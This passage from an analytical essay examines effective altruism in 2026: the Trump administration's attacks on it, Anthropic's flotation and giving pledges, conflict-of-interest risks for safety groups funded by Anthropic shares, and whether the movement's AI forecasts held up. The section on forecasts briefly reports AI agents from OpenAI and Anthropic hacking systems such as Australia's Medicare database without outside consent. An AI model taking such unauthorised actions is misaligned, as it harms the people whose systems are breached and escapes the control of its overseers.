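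His officials and allies then attacked effective altruism. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said EA-linked organisations belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation and would handicap America. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, blamed the movement for needless panic and spoke of an "attempted coup". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military into submission. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing a campaign to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

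The administration feared that regulation would let China get ahead, and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market lifted by AI companies. Forlini adds that EA was an easy target, because most members are left-leaning, highly educated white men and a few have argued for open borders. Mocking them was a way to discredit concerns about AI before Congress could pass laws to address them.

Sacks's claim had some basis, because for a decade one foundation had paid for much of the research, training and policy advice on the dangers of advanced AI. But the source of the money doesn't show that the warnings are false, and campaigning for regulation isn't a coup. The September warnings also came from people who were unlikely to be part of an EA plot. Two directors with close ties to the movement had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and Amodei has not identified as an effective altruist.

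The argument about China is stronger. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese ones could catch up, and they might take fewer precautions. But Trump also rejected an international slowdown, which would apply to China as well. The practical objection to an international slowdown is that each country would need a way to check that the other was keeping its word.

### Singer's reply

Peter Singer answered on 20 October. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, called the attacks bad faith and objected to a White House memo that accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families". He pointed out that GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save over 340,000 lives:

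$1.4 billion ÷ 340,000 ≈ $4,100 per life

He contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he said had probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths.

This is a good answer to the memo. Some members pay for work on shrimp welfare, because people farm so many shrimp, but most of the movement's recorded grants up to 2022 went to global health. It is a weaker answer to Sacks and Michael, who complained about AI policy, because a movement that saves many lives from malaria can still give bad advice about AI.

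Singer also argued that the public was on the movement's side, citing a poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about how fast AI was developing. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggested that hostility to AI had grown since the administration began its campaign. A single poll can't show that hostility grew, and people may worry about AI without having heard of EA.

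Singer also compared Trump's approval rating, which he gave as −26%, with the majority support for EA among people familiar with its ideas. But presidential approval polls survey the general public, whereas people familiar with EA are a much smaller group, many of whom probably learned about it because it appealed to them.

He proudly mentioned that The Economist had put EA on its cover as "this century's biggest idea", but left out the rest of the magazine's verdict. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), the editorial as reprinted in Hindustan Times, calls the movement "admirable, but dangerous" and remarks on how quickly it moved from academia to the centres of power. One can admire members' generosity and still worry about how much influence a few thousand like-minded people have acquired.

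### The flotation and the pledges

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion. Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, and the price had dropped to $87.64 by the close on 23 November, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

A month earlier the company had promised to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explained that the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. The fund might give to ordinary charities or directly to groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI. About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, which the company matches three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff.

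The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares. They hold about 1.69 billion between them, so at the flotation price their pledge comes to:

1.69 billion shares × 80% × $83 ≈ $112 billion

The table values all these promises at $83 a share. Its figures for the employees and the match are TechCrunch's estimates, which used a price of about $95 a share, scaled down to $83.

| Promise | Value at $83 | Position in late November 2026 |
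|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares to the fund, which it owns, but has set no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | Depends on what employees pledge |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year |

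The total is about $248 billion, or roughly a sixth of the company. Anthropic had put the share at about 20%, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

Hardly any of this has reached a charity. In its filing for the flotation, Anthropic described the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have yet to decide when to give, how much at a time or to whom. The value of the promises also changes daily. In late October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same shares at $79 billion, based on the latest private share price. Between the Thursday of the flotation and the following Monday, the estimate for everything except the founders' pledge fell by $12 billion, which is more than Coefficient Giving, the largest EA-linked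 funder, has directed to all its causes since 2014.

The company has made some smaller commitments in cash or services: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a scheme that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help the organisations use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The first $500,000 of the last commitment went to a food bank, two groups that help the poor and homeless, and a firefighters' toy programme. These are worthy causes, but Singer and Ord have spent years urging people to look beyond this kind of local giving. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That cause is close to the movement's concerns, but the money is political spending rather than charity.

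Anthropic's shareholders pay for part of its charitable giving. Weinberg noted in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had reported a large non-cash expense for this giving in the figures it showed to prospective investors.

### How much might reach EA causes

Nobody knows how much of the money will go to causes that effective altruists favour, and the donors may not have decided. Some of them think about charity much as effective altruists do. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls sharing a car with Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing how to investigate which causes do the most good. Woo (*What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*) expects unusual charities to benefit because many AI researchers have ties to the movement.

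But Amodei discussed his pledge in an essay that warned about extreme concentrations of wealth, an issue that is not one of the movement's main causes. The Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

The employees' money is the likeliest to reach EA causes soon, and an invented case gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that employees and the company's match together provide $66 billion, and that a tenth of it goes to such causes over ten years:

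$66 billion × 10% ÷ 10 years = $660 million a year

Coefficient Giving granted about $840 million in 2025, so even this modest share would nearly double what the largest funder gives. The figure would be much lower if the share price halved or if donors left the money in donor-advised funds. Donors who use these accounts get a tax deduction immediately but have no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

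Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe", though he thinks AI donors may feel more urgency. Charities are preparing for more donations anyway. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of $15 mobile phones so that more people can receive payments. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected other donors to give much more to such work.

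Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects a lot of new support for animal causes. But he said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. The FTX Future Fund's grantees had planned around a fortune that vanished within days in 2022. Anthropic is a real business, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its pledges are public. But a charity that hires staff now, counting on shares that a donor can't sell until next year, is taking a smaller version of the same risk.

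### A movement that funds itself

Critics on the left were as harsh as the Pentagon. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced EA because it justified hoarding wealth. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which counts against that argument, but they can still change their minds. They have also arranged to keep their power in the company, and will jointly control 50.1% of the shareholder vote on most matters. Each can give away up to 98% of the shares they held at the flotation without losing a say in how the founders use that vote. A separate trust limits that power because it can appoint most of the board.

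The most detailed criticism came from Jacob Davis. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), he accepted that the movement's charities against malaria do good, but argued that its money increasingly goes to its own members. Of the $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety. About $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. Davis thought the movement was breaking its own rules for choosing problems:

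- **Neglectedness:** with Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion, he wrote that few problems in history had been less neglected.
- **Tractability:** many people who worry about AI now agree that nobody has a reliable technical plan for making it safe.

He added that safety research often makes AI more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, was meant to make them do what people want, but it also made them more useful and easier to sell. In his view, the money mainly pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships that support a small, privileged group.

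Davis's point about neglect confuses investment in AI companies with spending on safety. Investors value Anthropic for the products it can sell, and a company can attract a trillion dollars while very little is spent on preventing its products from causing a disaster. Whether safety is neglected depends on how much people spend on it, and that amount has grown but is still tiny by comparison. A problem can also be worth working on before anyone has a complete plan for solving it. Medical researchers improved cancer treatment for decades without knowing how to cure most cancers.

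His figures are harder to answer. In the 2022 tally of the movement's grants, 63% of the money went to global health. The two sets of figures cover different funders, so they can't show exactly how much changed, but the largest funder now gives over three times as much to long-term risks as to the world's poorest people. Paying AI researchers to study AI isn't self-dealing in itself, any more than paying biologists to study malaria is. But a bed-net charity can count its nets and estimate the deaths it prevented, whereas an outsider can't easily tell whether a fellowship that produces another fellowship organiser has benefited anyone else.

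### Judging a company while holding its shares

On the day trading began, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists could not stop the industry because they were too closely tied to it and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. He wanted humanists to lead instead.

The first charge is about a conflict of interest. Suppose that a research group tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and spends $10 million a year. Some Anthropic employees give it 500,000 shares, worth about $44 million at the price on 23 November. The group then finds that Anthropic's newest model is unsafe to release. If publishing the finding lowers the share price by 10%, the group loses:

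$44 million × 10% = $4.4 million

That is more than five months of its budget. Its researchers may be honest, but they now have a reason to check an alarming result more carefully than a reassuring one, or to raise it with the company in private first. The problem is bigger for a group that campaigns for a law to halt the most advanced research, because such a law could wipe out much of the wealth that pays its staff.

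The group should sell the shares on the day it receives them. It would then have no stake in the share price, but it would still hope for another gift next year. The donors will usually still own Anthropic shares, work at Anthropic and have friends there. As Cremer argued about Open Philanthropy, people who depend on a funder can become careful even if it never threatens them.

Having many donors would normally reduce the problem, and Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has said he doesn't expect the organization to dominate the new giving. But a thousand employees with shares in the same company are much less independent than a thousand donors from different industries, because the same bad news would lose them all money.

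Moskovitz and Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic, transferred their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This was sensible, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well, so some of the conflict of interest remains.

There are also good replies to Williams. A donor who believes that AI could kill everybody has an unusually strong reason to pay for honest tests, because profits would be worthless if everybody died. Amodei called for a slower pace two months before his company went public. People also criticise their funders. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, and he has accused utilitarians at AI companies of being willing to risk human extinction for a universe full of happy machines.

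These replies show that the money doesn't buy everybody's silence, but nobody has measured how many people it makes more cautious. Amodei's call is also a limited test, because Anthropic would not lose its position in a slowdown that applied to every company. The safest course would be for any group that judges Anthropic to refuse money from the company and its staff, or at least declare it in every report. Refusing would leave some groups smaller, and governments or donors outside the industry would have to make up the difference.

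Williams's second charge has some basis in the movement's ideas. Most of the 10^52 future lives in Bostrom's calculation belonged to minds running on computers. MacAskill wants more people to study whether AI systems can be harmed. But a person can think that an AI might suffer and shouldn't be mistreated without wanting it to govern anyone, which is how people think about animals.

### Was the movement right about AI?

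Singer claimed that effective altruists had been "right for some time about AI". They had warned at least a decade earlier that AI would not necessarily do what people wanted. As evidence, he cited hacks by Anthropic's agents and recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked Australia's Medicare database and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

The forecast that AI would become powerful has held up well. In 2016 Karnofsky gave AI at least a 10% chance of transforming the world within 20 years. With ten years left, that number looks too low, if anything. One event can't prove a 10% forecast correct, but it can favour one forecaster over another. If a sceptic had put the chance at 1%, the arrival of such AI by 2036 would favour Karnofsky by ten to one (10% ÷ 1%), while its failure to arrive would favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to one (99% ÷ 90%).

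The forecast that AI would be hard to control has also held up well, though the evidence covers only part of it. In the hacks, agents did serious things that outsiders had not agreed to and that the companies failed to prevent. The hacks are also evidence against Karnofsky's 2012 suggestion that advanced AI could remain a mere tool. They don't show that a much more capable system would seize power or kill people, which is what the early advocates feared most.

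The movement deserves credit for taking the danger seriously when most AI researchers ignored it, but Yudkowsky and others had warned of it years before EA had a name.

Even if the movement predicted the danger correctly, that work may not have made anybody safer. The agents in Singer's examples belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that people in the movement had backed for the sake of safety. If the incidents support the forecast, they also show that these companies did not prevent the kind of failure the movement had predicted.

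The incidents might have been much worse without the research that members funded, but they might also have come later if Anthropic had never joined the AI race. Nobody can know how the past ten years would have gone without effective altruism, so the evidence that the movement's forecast was right is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced the danger.

### What the attention did to membership

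Published membership figures can't yet show whether the attacks drew people to effective altruism or drove them away. The growth CEA reported for 2025 predates the dispute, and the last detailed member survey is from 2024.

Pollard writes that the movement's ideas are "rebounding" in the technology circles that expect to profit from AI companies going public, which are a small and wealthy group. Elsewhere, government hostility might make students curious about EA, or make people who need to work with officials even keener to avoid the name. The prospect of Anthropic's money may also attract people who care more about the grants than the ideas, as Rosenfeld feared when Bankman-Fried was funding the movement.
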